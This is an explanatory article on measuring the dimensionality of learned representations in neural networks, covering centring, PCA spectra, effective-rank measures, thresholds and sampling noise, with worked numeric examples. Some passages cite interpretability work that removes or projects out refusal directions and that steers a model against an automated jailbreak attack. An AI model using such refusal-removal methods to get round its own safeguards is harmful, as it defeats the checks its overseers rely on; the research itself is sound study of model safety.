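# Estimating the dimensionality of learned representations in neural networks

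## What it means for a concept to have a dimension

The dimensionality of a learned representation is the number of independent directions a neural network uses to hold information, either in a whole layer or for a single concept such as refusal, truth or the day of the week. Each layer turns its input into a long list of numbers, and a concept may appear in that list as movement along one fixed direction, along several, or along a curve. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained networks, have many methods for counting these directions. The methods often give different counts for the same network, partly because they measure different things under the name "dimensionality" and partly because the data are finite and noisy.

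Much of the interest in the dimension of concepts comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, and count 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak version, in which some do. A feature can also be linear without being one-dimensional. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found language models that place the days of the week on a circle, which needs two directions. They still call such a feature linear because it lies in a small flat subspace. Yao, Li and Liu (2026),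 in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that studies that appear to examine the same representation may be testing different ones.

The number of directions used to represent a concept matters in practice. A developer can monitor a model by scoring each activation's position along one direction, but the score misses any part of the concept that varies along a second. The same problem arises in steering, which means changing activations while the model runs to alter its output. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) note that one direction is often enough to steer binary concepts such as refusal, but that researchers generally do not know in advance how many to use for concepts with many values, such as animals or countries. Using too many directions can also cause problems. In *A Low-Rank Subspace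 Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) removed the directions belonging to one category of refusal and found that the model's decisions in other categories often shifted about as much as in the targeted one. They used only two directions per category because using more caused more side effects.

### From activation vectors to a spectrum

An activation vector is the list of d numbers that one layer produces for one input, or for one token of it (a token is a word or a piece of a word). The model's designers choose d. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) lists it as 768 for GPT-2, 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B and 5,120 for Mistral Small 3. The vector is a point in activation space, which has one axis per number. In the usual picture, described in *Mechanistic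 Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the point lies at some distance along each of thousands of directions, many of which the trained model uses as features of the input. A direction can be any mixture of the axes, so a concept need not have its own neuron.

To estimate a dimension, a researcher runs N inputs through the network, records one activation vector for each and stacks them as the rows of an N × d data matrix. Saglam and colleagues, for instance, recorded the vector at the last token of each scientific abstract, for up to 20,000 abstracts per topic. The number of inputs limits the estimate, because N vectors span at most N directions, however large d is.

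The next step is centring, which means subtracting the average activation vector from every row, because the activations are not centred on zero. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) describes each activation as the sum of a component common to all words and a component specific to the word. Without centring, a researcher mostly measures the common component. In uncentred activations from CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into one space, *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) attributes about 50% of the explained variance to the leading direction, which is the mean.

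For example, the four activation vectors (13, 7), (7, 1), (11, 3) and (9, 5) have d = 2 coordinates each and mean (10, 4). Subtracting the mean gives the centred vectors (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The covariance matrix has one row and one column per coordinate, and each entry is the average product of two centred coordinates. Each coordinate has variance (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5, and their covariance is (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4, so the matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). In general, the covariance matrix is C = XᵀX/N, where the rows of X are the N centred vectors.

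An eigenvector of this matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Multiplying C by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), so the diagonal (1, 1) has eigenvalue 9. Multiplying C by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so the other diagonal has eigenvalue 1. For a covariance matrix, each eigenvalue equals the variance of the data along its direction. The total variance is 10, which is also the sum of the two coordinate variances, and the first diagonal accounts for 90% of it. Principal component analysis (PCA) is this procedure in d dimensions. The eigenvectors are the principal directions, and the eigenvalues in decreasing order are the spectrum, which here is (9, 1).

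Without centring, the same four points give a matrix with rows (105, 44) and (44, 21). Its larger eigenvalue is about 123.8 out of a total of 126, or 98%, and the corresponding direction lies within two degrees of the mean vector (10, 4). The result no longer shows the diagonal along which the points vary most.

The spectrum also depends on the units of the coordinates. Stretching the activation space threefold along (1, −1) raises the eigenvalue there from 1 to 9 and makes a lopsided cloud round, but the number of non-zero eigenvalues stays at two. Yao and colleagues show that any invertible linear map preserves exact rank, while only rotations, shifts and uniform scaling preserve the participation ratio, which summarizes how evenly the variance spreads over the directions.

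### Four meanings of "dimension"

The linear dimension of a set of points is the number of directions needed to span it after centring, which equals the number of non-zero eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. In recorded activations almost every direction has some variance, so researchers instead count the eigenvalues that are large enough to matter. Most of the dispute is about what counts as large enough.

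The intrinsic dimension of a set, which may be curved, is the number of coordinates needed to move along it. Points on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), have intrinsic dimension 1 because the single number θ locates each of them. Their linear dimension is 2. If the angles are spread evenly, the variance is ½ along every direction in the plane, so dropping either axis loses half the total variance.

A representation's intrinsic dimension can be far smaller than the number of principal directions needed to capture a fixed share of its variance. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, analysed populations in which each neuron responds most strongly to one preferred angle, with a bell-shaped response around it. The joint activity traces a closed loop, so its intrinsic dimension is 1, but the loop bends through many directions, and the number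 of principal directions needed grows in inverse proportion to the width of the bell curve. When the neurons encode D variables instead of one, that number grows exponentially with D. The result is mathematical and holds without noise and with unlimited data, so better recordings would not close the gap.

Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, trained a recurrent network with 256 units to respond in the direction of a stimulus as soon as it appeared. Two variables, the time within the trial and the angle of the response, should locate any state of the network. A method based on the spectrum gave seven dimensions, while their own method, based on distances within small neighbourhoods, gave 2.35. Both figures are valid because the network's states lie on a roughly two-dimensional surface that curves through several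 more dimensions. Some studies therefore report both, as *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) does for the same set of activations.

The number of directions needed to read a concept is a different quantity. Researchers measure it by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activation vector as input, and finding the smallest number of directions from which it still predicts the concept well. The result depends on what the probe is trained to predict. For points on the circle, one direction is enough to tell the upper half from the lower half, since the sign of the second coordinate distinguishes them. Recovering θ itself takes both coordinates, because θ and −θ share the first one. Lee and colleagues report that, in a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes reached 62–75% accuracy at telling black stones from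 white ones but 99% at telling "my stone" from "your stone", so the concept had a simple linear form only under the second definition.

Being able to read a concept from one subspace does not show that the concept is absent from the rest of the activations. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, used two methods to estimate the subspace that carries gender in BERT, a text model. Each subspace preserved everything a probe could read about gender from the full activations, but much of the gender information was also readable outside the subspace found by ordinary logistic regression. Counting the dimensions of such a subspace therefore gives the size of one subspace sufficient for reading the concept, and there may be others.

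The number of directions needed to change a model's behaviour is another separate quantity. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, when a concept becomes readable from the activations, from its use, when later computation relies on it to produce the output. A probe can only establish formation. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, tested use by altering the activations along a single direction. They could control whether two language models produced singular or plural verbs, but the same approach failed for grammatical gender in French, although one would expect a single direction to work equally well for both concepts because each involves a choice between two forms.

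### The matrix behind the estimate

Any of these methods needs a matrix to work on, and the choice of rows often settles the answer before the analysis begins.

| Rows of the matrix | Highest possible linear dimension after centring | What the spectrum describes |
|---|---|---|
| All N activation vectors | the smaller of N − 1 and d | everything that varies between inputs |
| Means of K classes | the smaller of K − 1 and d | differences between the labelled classes |
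| Differences between N pairs of prompts | the smaller of N − 1 and d | how the contrast varies from pair to pair |
| M direction vectors | the smaller of M − 1 and d | how far separate estimates disagree |

If the matrix contains all activations, its spectrum mixes the concept with topic, style and grammar. A large estimate then describes the layer's response to that set of inputs and gives little information about any one concept.

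Averaging activations within classes removes much of the mixture, but it also limits the dimension that can be measured. If the mean activations for the seven weekdays are centred, they sum to zero, so each equals minus the sum of the other six and the matrix of means has rank at most six. In general, K centred class means span at most K − 1 dimensions, and Guerner and colleagues build this limit into their definition of a concept subspace. Appapogu and colleagues instead stack the differences between every pair of class means. For the weekdays this gives 21 rows, but each is a combination of the same seven means, so the rank is still at most six. Seven groups of randomly chosen prompts would generally give six as well, so an estimate of six for the weekdays is nearly uninformative, while an estimate of two would be informative.

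The standard way to find a direction for a binary concept is the difference in means: average the activations of the examples that have the concept, average those that lack it, and subtract. This produces one vector whatever the data look like, so it can't show that the concept is one-dimensional. Splitting the prompts by whether their word count is odd or even would also produce one vector. Researchers need other tests, such as whether a probe can still detect the concept after they remove the direction, or whether other directions also change behaviour. The 2024 claim by Andy Arditi and colleagues that a single direction mediates refusal rests on interventions of this kind, in which they added the vector to activations or projected its direction out. Yao and colleagues observe that the vector's length matters when one adds it but not when one projects it out.

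Paired differences keep more of the structure than a single difference in means. A researcher writes matched prompts, one that elicits the behaviour and one that suppresses it, and records the difference between the two activation vectors for each pair. N pairs can reveal up to N directions. Centring these differences removes their mean, which equals the difference in means between the two sets of prompts. If every pair differed by the same nonzero vector, the uncentred matrix would have rank one and the centred matrix would have rank zero. Sharma and colleagues centre their paired differences before extracting directions so that the components reflect variation among the contrasts and not the average offset. An uncentred analysis of the same pairs would also include that offset, so it could give different subspaces.

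The spectrum of the differences also cannot be deduced from the spectrum of either side. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, point out that for paired activations U and V, the covariance of U − V is Cov(U) + Cov(V) − Cov(U, V) − Cov(V, U). Along a single direction where both sides have variance 4, the difference has variance 8 if the two sides are uncorrelated, but only 2 if their covariance is 3. Matching the two prompts well therefore cancels the variance they share, while poor matching can double the unwanted variance.

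In the remaining kind of matrix, each row is already an estimated direction, such as the weight vector of a probe. Sometimes the researcher chooses the rank in advance. For example, one method that Appapogu and colleagues test uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The method takes the span of the k dictionary directions that best track the concept, so k sets the dimension. When the rows are repeated estimates, the spectrum is more informative, but longer rows have more influence on it unless all rows are first scaled to equal length. Mixing types of direction is also a problem, because they change differently when a coordinate is rescaled. Multiplying a coordinate by three triples the corresponding entry of a difference in means but divides that of an equivalent probe's weight vector by three.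 Yao and colleagues treat this contrast as a difference in kind between the two objects. If a matrix contains both, its spectrum depends on how they happen to align in the chosen coordinates.

### What counts as noise

A language model normally computes its activations deterministically from the text, as Guerner and colleagues assume in their basic set-up. The same prompt gives the same vector each time, apart from small rounding differences. Noise in this setting therefore usually comes from differences between prompts and from sampling, rather than from random disturbance inside the network. In a study of refusal, for example, prompts differ in topic, wording, length and surrounding context, all of which move the activation vector in ways unrelated to refusal. The researcher has also sampled only some of the possible prompts, and a fresh sample would give a somewhat different covariance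 matrix.

Sampling error shrinks as N grows. Variation from topic and wording stays in the covariance of all activations at any N, but averaging reduces it. If this variation has variance 1 along some direction, its contribution to the mean of 100 independently chosen prompts has variance 0.01. Which variation counts as unrelated to the concept depends on the study. The biographies that Naowarat and colleagues used are labeled for both gender and profession, and a study of either concept has to treat the other as noise.

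The division breaks down when the unwanted variation is correlated with the concept. Guerner and colleagues give a toy case in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and makes up 30% of occurrences, while "go" occurs only in the singular and makes up the other 70%. Knowing the verb then gives 0.88 bits of information about number, which is all there is. A probe could read number perfectly from a direction that encodes only the choice of verb, and a larger sample with the same imbalance would not reveal the mistake. Separating number from verb choice requires inputs in which both verbs occur in both forms.

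### A running example with a known answer

Since nobody knows the true dimension of a concept in a real network, it helps to have a synthetic case where the truth is available. The example has d = 1,000 coordinates, each with independent noise of variance 1. Three perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and u₃, each of length one, carry extra signal variance of 24, 8 and 1. One activation vector is

x = √24·a·u₁ + √8·b·u₂ + c·u₃ + ε,

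where a, b and c are independent random scores with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn from a normal distribution, and ε holds the 1,000 noise values, also normal. Signal and noise add, so the total variances along the three signal directions are 25, 9 and 2. The other 997 directions have variance 1. The true spectrum is 25, 9, 2, followed by 997 ones.

Even in this example, the dimension depends on which definition is used. The signal alone has linear and intrinsic dimension 3, because the three scores vary freely and fill the space they span. With the noise included, both become 1,000. Reading the score a takes one direction, and reading all three takes three. The number of directions needed to change behaviour is undefined until some output depends on the scores.

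The noise here has equal variance in every direction, which makes the signal easier to find than in a real model, where topic and wording produce far more variance along some directions than along others. The signal is still hard to see. If u₁ weighs all 1,000 coordinates equally, the strongest signal raises the variance of each coordinate only from 1 to 1.024, too little to notice by inspecting the coordinates one at a time. Along u₁, the variance is 25 times that of a noise direction. The three signal directions together hold 36 of the total variance of 1,033, about 3.5%.

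## How variance is spread across directions

Several standard measures summarize in one number how evenly a spectrum's variance is spread across directions. Researchers often treat that number as the dimension of the representation, and they call more than one of these measures "effective rank". For the running example, which has three signal directions, the measures range from 41 to 936.

### Five measures and their formulas

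Let λ₁ be the largest eigenvalue, λ₂ the next, and so on down to λ_d, and let Λ be their sum, the total variance. Dividing each eigenvalue by Λ gives its share of the variance, pᵢ = λᵢ/Λ. All five measures depend only on these shares, so multiplying every activation by the same nonzero constant doesn't change them.

| Measure | Formula | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| First component's share | p₁ = λ₁/Λ | the largest eigenvalue and the total |
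| Stable rank | Λ/λ₁ = 1/p₁ | the same two numbers, expressed as a count |
| Variance-threshold rank | smallest k with p₁ + … + p_k ≥ τ | the chosen share τ and the leading eigenvalues |
| Participation ratio | Λ²/Σλᵢ² = 1/Σpᵢ² | mostly the larger shares |
| Entropy rank | exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ) | all shares, with more weight on small ones |

If the largest direction holds a quarter of the variance, the stable rank is 4, no matter how the rest is spread. The variance-threshold rank does not depend on how evenly the variance is divided among the directions it counts. With τ = 90%, it is 2 whether the top two directions hold 80% and 10% of the variance or 45% each.

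The participation ratio and the entropy rank use all the variance shares pᵢ but weight them differently. In the sum Σpᵢ², a direction with half the variance adds 0.25 and a direction with 1% adds 0.0001. In the entropy, the same two directions add 0.35 and 0.046. A long tail of weak directions therefore raises the entropy rank much more than the participation ratio.

When k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the stable rank, participation ratio and entropy rank all equal k. The 90% rank can be less than k; for 1,000 equal eigenvalues, it is 900. When the nonzero eigenvalues are unequal, the stable rank is the smallest of the first three measures and the entropy rank is the largest. For example, if one direction has variance 50 and fifty others have variance 1 each, the stable rank is 2, the participation ratio 3.9, the entropy rank 14.1 and the 90% rank 41. If the same total variance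 were split equally between two directions, all four would be 2.

### The running example

The table shows these measures for the true spectrum of the running example (25, 9, 2 and 997 ones) and for its signal alone (24, 8 and 1).

| Measure | Signal and noise together | Signal alone |
|---|---|---|
| First component's share | 2.4% | 72.7% |
| Stable rank | 41 | 1.38 |
| Participation ratio | 625 | 1.70 |
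| Entropy rank | 936 | 1.98 |
| 90% rank | 897 | 2 |

With the noise included, all the measures give counts far above three. Each noise direction holds only about 0.1% of the variance, but all 997 together hold 96.5%, so the measures mostly reflect the number of noise coordinates. If the activation space had 100 coordinates instead of 1,000 and the signal stayed the same, the participation ratio would fall from 625 to 22, the 90% rank from 897 to 87 and the stable rank from 41 to 5.3.

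With the noise gone, all the counts are below three, the number of signal directions. The third direction holds 3% of the signal variance, so it adds little to any measure that weights directions by variance. A participation ratio of 1.70 correctly describes a signal that lies mostly along one direction, but a researcher still needs three scores to reconstruct that signal.

These figures are computed from the true spectrum. Estimating the spectrum from limited data would shift all of them. A corrected participation ratio, which uses repeated measurements to cancel noise, could remove the error only in the left-hand column.

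### Choosing a threshold

No general principle favours a variance threshold of 90% over one of 95%. For the signal alone, thresholds of 70%, 90% and 99% give ranks of 1, 2 and 3. For signal and noise together, thresholds of 50%, 90% and 95% give ranks of 484, 897 and 949.

Thresholds matter as much in real models. In *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, Kim (2026) studied the feed-forward layers of 58 open-weight language models. These layers process each token separately, expanding its activation into a wider list of numbers and then compressing it again. For each layer, Kim counted the principal directions needed to reconstruct activations with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to the originals. The paper calls this count intrinsic dimensionality, but it measures linear dimensionality. In Qwen2.5-3B, the counts added up to 61% of the total width of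 these layers. Lowering the threshold to 0.97 reduced that to 43%.

The estimate also depends on which quantity is thresholded. In the third layer of the same model (layer 2, counting from zero), one direction met a threshold on explained variance, while directions numbering a tenth of the layer's width reached an average cosine of only 0.73. The criteria can disagree because average cosine weights all tokens equally, while explained variance weights them by squared length. If one token in a hundred has an activation 100 times longer than the rest, its direction can account for 99% of the variance even if it describes none of the others.

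A fixed threshold can still support comparisons between layers. In 76% of the models Kim measured, the middle third of the layers had higher counts than the layers at the two ends. Kim then trained smaller copies of four models, keeping the total feed-forward width the same but dividing it differently among layers. Copies whose widths followed the measured counts scored 0.5 to 2.5 points higher, averaged over five benchmarks, than copies with equal widths. Copies that reversed the measured pattern scored lowest for all four models. The counts were therefore informative about which layers needed more width, although their absolute size depended on the threshold.

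### A rank of one from 55 probes

The threshold rank can be low for a reason unrelated to the question a researcher is asking. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct represents harmfulness. For each of 55 categories of harmful request, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons, they trained a linear probe to tell 10 harmful prompts from 10 ordinary requests. They stacked the probes' weight vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values, whose squares measure how much of the matrix lies along each direction. In every layer except the second-to-last, one direction accounted for at least 95% of the sum of these squares. They concluded that the harmfulness subspace is low-rank.

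They don't mention subtracting the average weight vector, and without that step a shared mean alone can produce the result. Suppose 55 probes have an average weight vector of length 1, and each probe deviates from it by a vector of length 0.22 (squared length 0.05). Suppose also that the deviations are perpendicular to the average and spread evenly over the 54 directions that 55 centred vectors can span. The average direction then holds 1/1.05, or 95.2%, of the uncentred total squared length, so the 95% rank is 1. After centring, the 95% rank of the same vectors is 52.

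Each probe separates harmful prompts from ordinary requests, so whatever generally distinguishes the two can enter all 55 weight vectors. This is an obvious reason for the probes to share a mean. The reported rank is good evidence that the probes point in nearly the same direction, but it gives no information about how many directions distinguish prompts about weapons from prompts about scams.

In the same study, Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. Average accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87%, so information about harmfulness was also available outside the original direction. The new probes were less alike than the originals, with no single direction holding 95% of their total in any layer, though one held at least 84% in every layer. Shah and colleagues also grouped the original weight vectors by similarity,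 and the groups matched the dataset's broader category headings no better than chance. Centring cannot change that result, because this kind of grouping depends only on distances between vectors. The differences between probes may therefore be mostly sampling error, which would be unsurprising with 10 harmful prompts per category.

Steering along the shared direction cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack on Llama from 94% to 50%, but the same procedure left the rate on a Qwen model at 100%.

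### Comparing one spectrum with another

Many studies compare the breadth of the spectra of two sets of activations instead of reporting absolute counts. Razdan and Balamurugan did this for seven traits, including sycophancy, hallucination and humour, in three language models. For each trait, they recorded 100 activations under instructions that elicit it and 100 under opposing instructions. They built one conceptor from the trait-eliciting activations and another from the paired differences between the two sets. A conceptor is a soft filter that replaces each eigenvalue λ of a covariance matrix with λ/(λ + α⁻²), where the researcher chooses α. Large eigenvalues map close to 1 and small ones close to 0. Razdan and Balamurugan computed the entropy rank and the 90% rank from these filtered values. In all 21 combinations of model and trait, both ranks were higher for the paired differences than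 for the trait-eliciting activations.

Differences between matched prompts' activations can have a higher participation ratio than the activations themselves even when no trait is involved, because subtraction cancels the variance the prompts share. A higher ratio therefore doesn't by itself show that the contrast between having a trait and lacking it takes more directions than the trait-eliciting activations do. Suppose the activations on each side of the pairs have variance 90 along a topic direction, with correlation 0.99 between the sides, and variance 1 along each of ten other directions, with no correlation between the sides. The participation ratio of either side is 1.2. In the differences, the topic direction has a variance of only 1.8 and the other ten have variance 2 each, so the participation ratio rises to 11.0.

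Restricting the data to similar inputs can lower the count instead. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, wanted to flag unsafe inputs using a detector built only from safe ones. They used a sparse autoencoder to turn each activation into 16,384 features, most of them zero, and divided the safe inputs into clusters. In each cluster they kept only the most frequently active features and computed the 90% rank of what remained. The median rank was 17.5 for GPT-OSS 20B, 20 for Qwen3 8B, 22 for Llama 3 8B, 36 for Qwen2 1.5B and 40.5 for Ministral 8B.

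Comparing these ranks with 16,384 is misleading, because the 90% ranks for the first three models were already only 72, 43 and 78 with all features and all safe inputs included. Clustering and feature selection together therefore lowered the ranks by a factor of about two to four and a half. In GPT-OSS 20B, using one common set of features for all the safe inputs gave a rank of 18, almost the same as the median for separate clusters, so most of the reduction in that model came from selecting features.

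A lower rank also did not make a better detector. Chen and colleagues scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe input receives a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen safe one. Averaged over five models, the detector with one shared set of features reached 0.904, while the version with a separate set for each cluster, which had the lower median rank in all three models, reached 0.790. A standard method that used the full covariance of the original activations, without clusters or sparse features, reached 0.893.

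Other researchers use these measures to follow a network during training. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *NerVE*, trained language models with 71 million to 1.3 billion parameters and tracked the spectrum of each feed-forward layer before and after its nonlinearity, the step that applies a function such as "set negative values to zero" to every coordinate. They recorded the participation ratio, the entropy and a third quantity called early enrichment:

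EEE = (2/D) Σₖ (p₁ + … + pₖ − k/D),

where D is the number of coordinates. It compares the running total of the variance shares with the straight line that an even spectrum would produce. It is near 0 for an even spectrum and near 1 when a few directions hold almost everything. On the running example it is 0.03 with the noise included and 0.998 for the signal alone.

In GPT-2 models, the participation ratio and entropy rose after the nonlinearity, and early enrichment fell. Jha and Reagen interpret this to mean that the nonlinearity puts variance back into directions the layer had left nearly unused. They also found that GPT-2 reached a higher participation ratio and predicted text better with GELU, a smooth nonlinearity, than with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

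A layer's spectrum can become flatter without the layer representing more variables. Suppose a number t is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and two units receive t and −t. Before the nonlinearity, the points lie on a straight line and the participation ratio is 1. Setting negative values to zero bends the line into an L shape. The covariance eigenvalues are then 1/6 and 1/24, and the participation ratio is 1.47. The points now span two linear dimensions, but each point's position still depends only on t.

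### Does high variance mean importance?

Keeping the leading principal directions and discarding the rest assumes that a network relies most on the directions where its activations vary most. The covariance matrix cannot establish this, because it describes the activations and not what later layers compute from them. If a later layer computes w·x, principal direction uᵢ contributes (w·uᵢ)²λᵢ to the variance of the output. In the running example, suppose a later unit adds 0.1 times the coordinate along u₁ to 5 times the coordinate along u₃. Then u₁, which has variance 25, contributes 0.25 to the output variance, while u₃, which has variance 2 (0.2% of the total), contributes 50.

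Neuroscientists face the same problem when they study how brain regions communicate. *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* (Wu and Pillow, 2025) describes a model in which the activity of one region linearly predicts the activity of another. Patterns in the first region that have no effect on the second lie in "private dimensions". The model allows a private dimension to have the largest variance in its region.

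In experiments on language models, only some of the leading directions affected the output. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, gave six models prompts with five worked examples of a task, such as finding antonyms, followed by a new question. The first 30 principal directions held 40–90% of the variance in activations with roughly 5,000 coordinates. They note that the models may not use those directions. To check, they measured how well each answer's coordinate along a direction could be predicted from the coordinates of the question word and the separator before the answer. They then changed the activations along the three best-predicted directions or, by the same amount, along the three worst-predicted ones.

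In three of the four models tested, changes along the best-predicted directions altered the answer in 96–100% of prompts, compared with 1–25% for the worst-predicted directions. In the fourth, Gemma 3 27B, the ranges were 9–72% for the best-predicted directions and 0–6% for the worst-predicted. All six directions were among the 30 with the most variance, so a high-variance direction may have little influence on the task.

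Discarding low-variance directions can also hurt performance. Kim divided the same total width among the layers of a smaller copy of Gemma 3 4B in two ways, using either the cosine threshold or a threshold on explained variance. In two middle layers where a single direction held more than 90% of the variance, the variance rule kept 2,176 and 128 of the 10,240 units, while the cosine rule kept 8,064 and 8,448. The variance-rule copy scored 52.6 on average, below the cosine-rule copy (54.2) and a copy with equal widths (53.4). In Qwen2.5-3B, which had one such layer near its input, the two rules gave equal results. Other layers also differed between the copies, so Kim could not isolate the effect of the two narrow layers, but the result fits the view that they needed much more than their dominant direction.

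### Concepts in low-variance directions

In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) ran the broadest test of where concepts lie, covering 17 language models. They used the spectrum of the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token and turns the model's final activation into a score for each possible next token. For each of 27 concepts, mostly grammatical or semantic relations between words, they averaged the differences between the activations of paired words to get a concept vector v. The fraction of v's squared length along eigenvector uᵢ is (v·uᵢ)²/‖v‖². They summed these fractions from the highest-variance eigenvector to the lowest and compared the running total with the cumulative variance.

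If a concept vector were distributed in proportion to variance, the two totals would match. The signed area between them is negative when the vector lies disproportionately in low-variance directions. Its average over concepts was negative in all 17 models, with a mean of −0.28.

That comparison overstates the result, because random vectors also score between −0.16 and −0.28, depending on the model. Their scores are negative because a random vector's squared length is, on average, spread evenly across the eigenvectors, while the variance is concentrated in the leading ones. Concept vectors lay further into the low-variance directions than random vectors of the same length in 13 of the 17 models, by 0.08 on average. The exceptions were Mistral 7B, OLMoE and the two Llama 3.2 models.

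Acharya and colleagues repeated the analysis with concept vectors from sparse autoencoders and probes, which do not involve subtracting paired activations, and again found negative values. These ranged from −0.17 to −0.28, which is within the range for random vectors, so they add little evidence that concept vectors differ from random ones. The contrast was clearer in the unembedding matrices of four models, where differences between the rows of paired words lay mostly in high-variance directions, while differences between random pairs of rows did not.

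The study does not show that PCA on activations would miss these concepts. The variances were computed over the vocabulary rows, and a direction with low variance among those rows could have high variance among the activations. The authors acknowledge that the covariance of the activations may have additional structure. They also restrict their claims to concepts that word pairs can express, which leaves out ideas such as honesty or planning.

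High-variance directions also mattered in their tests. In six of eight models, probes predicted a word's part of speech better from the top tenth of the eigenvectors than from the bottom tenth, though the gap was small. In Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracies were 64% and 63%. Probes on full activations reached 78–86%. In four of five models, steering along the part of each concept vector that lay in the top tenth disrupted the prediction of ordinary text more than steering along the part in the bottom tenth. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the top part raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 4.8%, compared with 1.8% for the bottom part. The researchers compared the two only at steering strengths that left the model usable, a limit they set after seeing the results. High-variance directions may therefore have a broad influence on fluent text, while particular word meanings lie in other directions.

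### Variance as a description of spread

Researchers who use these measures can reasonably reply that they never meant them to count the dimensions a model uses. Razdan and Balamurugan write that the entropy rank and 90% rank in their study measure how the conceptor's values spread across directions, not the dimensionality of a behavioural mechanism. They treat the broader spectra of paired differences as a reason to try steering with those differences, not as evidence that such steering would work.

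Their other results support this caution. They measured concentration as the sum of a conceptor's eigenvalues divided by the participation ratio of those eigenvalues. On six word tasks, such as antonyms and country–capital pairs, higher concentration went with lower scores for conceptor steering (rank correlation −0.46). For the seven traits, concentration had no clear relation to how much steering changed the trait (0.10).

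Agreement between several measures is also weaker evidence than it seems. Razdan and Balamurugan computed 48 spectral summaries for one model, and 21 of them completely separated the word tasks from the traits. Many of the 48 are transformations or combinations of the same few quantities, so the 21 successes are not independent findings.

Even a descriptive comparison depends on which tokens the activations come from. The word tasks had higher average concentration than the traits in all three models when both sets of activations came from the last prompt token, and also when both came from generated text. The order reversed in all three models when the word-task activations came from generated text and the trait activations came from the last prompt token.

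## What limited samples and noise do to a spectrum

The figures in the previous section came from the true spectrum of the running example, which is known only because the example is synthetic. A researcher studying a real network must estimate the spectrum from N activation vectors. Statisticians call the eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix "population eigenvalues" and those computed from data "sample eigenvalues". The two differ systematically, and the size of the difference depends mainly on the ratio of coordinates to samples, c = d/N. Three effects of limited sampling are eigenvalue spreading, eigenvalue bias and eigenvector inconsistency, names that *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) takes from the statisticians Johnstone and Paul. All three remain however large N is, as long as d is large in proportion.

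### At most N − 1 directions

N centred activation vectors span at most N − 1 directions because they sum to zero, so all but N − 1 eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix must be exactly zero. For example, one activation vector from each of 200 prompts in a 4,096-dimensional space gives at most 199 non-zero eigenvalues. At least 95% of the eigenvalues are therefore zero, regardless of the model.

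The ceiling also limits the measures of spread. With N = 500, the sample stable rank, participation ratio and entropy rank of the running example cannot exceed 499, although its true entropy rank is 936. The true 90% rank is 897, but the sample value cannot exceed 450, because the largest 450 of 499 eigenvalues must hold at least 90% of their total.

Sampling leaves the total variance about right on average, so the variance missing from the empty directions is added to the other eigenvalues. At N = 500, a total of about 1,033 is spread over 499 eigenvalues. Their average is 2.07, about twice the average over all 1,000 directions.

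### Equal noise gives unequal eigenvalues

Suppose the activations are pure noise with variance 1 in every direction, so that all 1,000 population eigenvalues equal 1. In a sample of 500, the variance of each coordinate differs from 1 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the largest of the 1,000 variances is about 1.2. But PCA finds the direction of greatest sample variance among all combinations of the coordinates, and the variance along that direction is about 5.8.

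Marchenko and Pastur (1967), in *Distribution of eigenvalues for some sets of random matrices*, worked out how such eigenvalues are distributed. For independent noise of variance σ², as d and N grow with d/N approaching c, the non-zero sample eigenvalues fill the interval from a = σ²(1 − √c)² to b = σ²(1 + √c)², with density

f(x) = √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πcσ²x).

If c is greater than 1, a fraction 1 − 1/c of the eigenvalues are exactly zero. The upper limit b is called the Marchenko–Pastur edge. The law describes the bulk of the eigenvalues and by itself would allow a few beyond the edge. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, cite a further result that the largest noise eigenvalue converges to b, which rules these out.

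With d = 1,000, the non-zero noise eigenvalues range from 0.17 to 5.83 at N = 500 and from 0.31 to 2.09 at N = 5,000. Getting all of them within 10% of the true value of 1 takes about 420 samples per coordinate, or about 1.7 million activation vectors for a layer with 4,096 coordinates.

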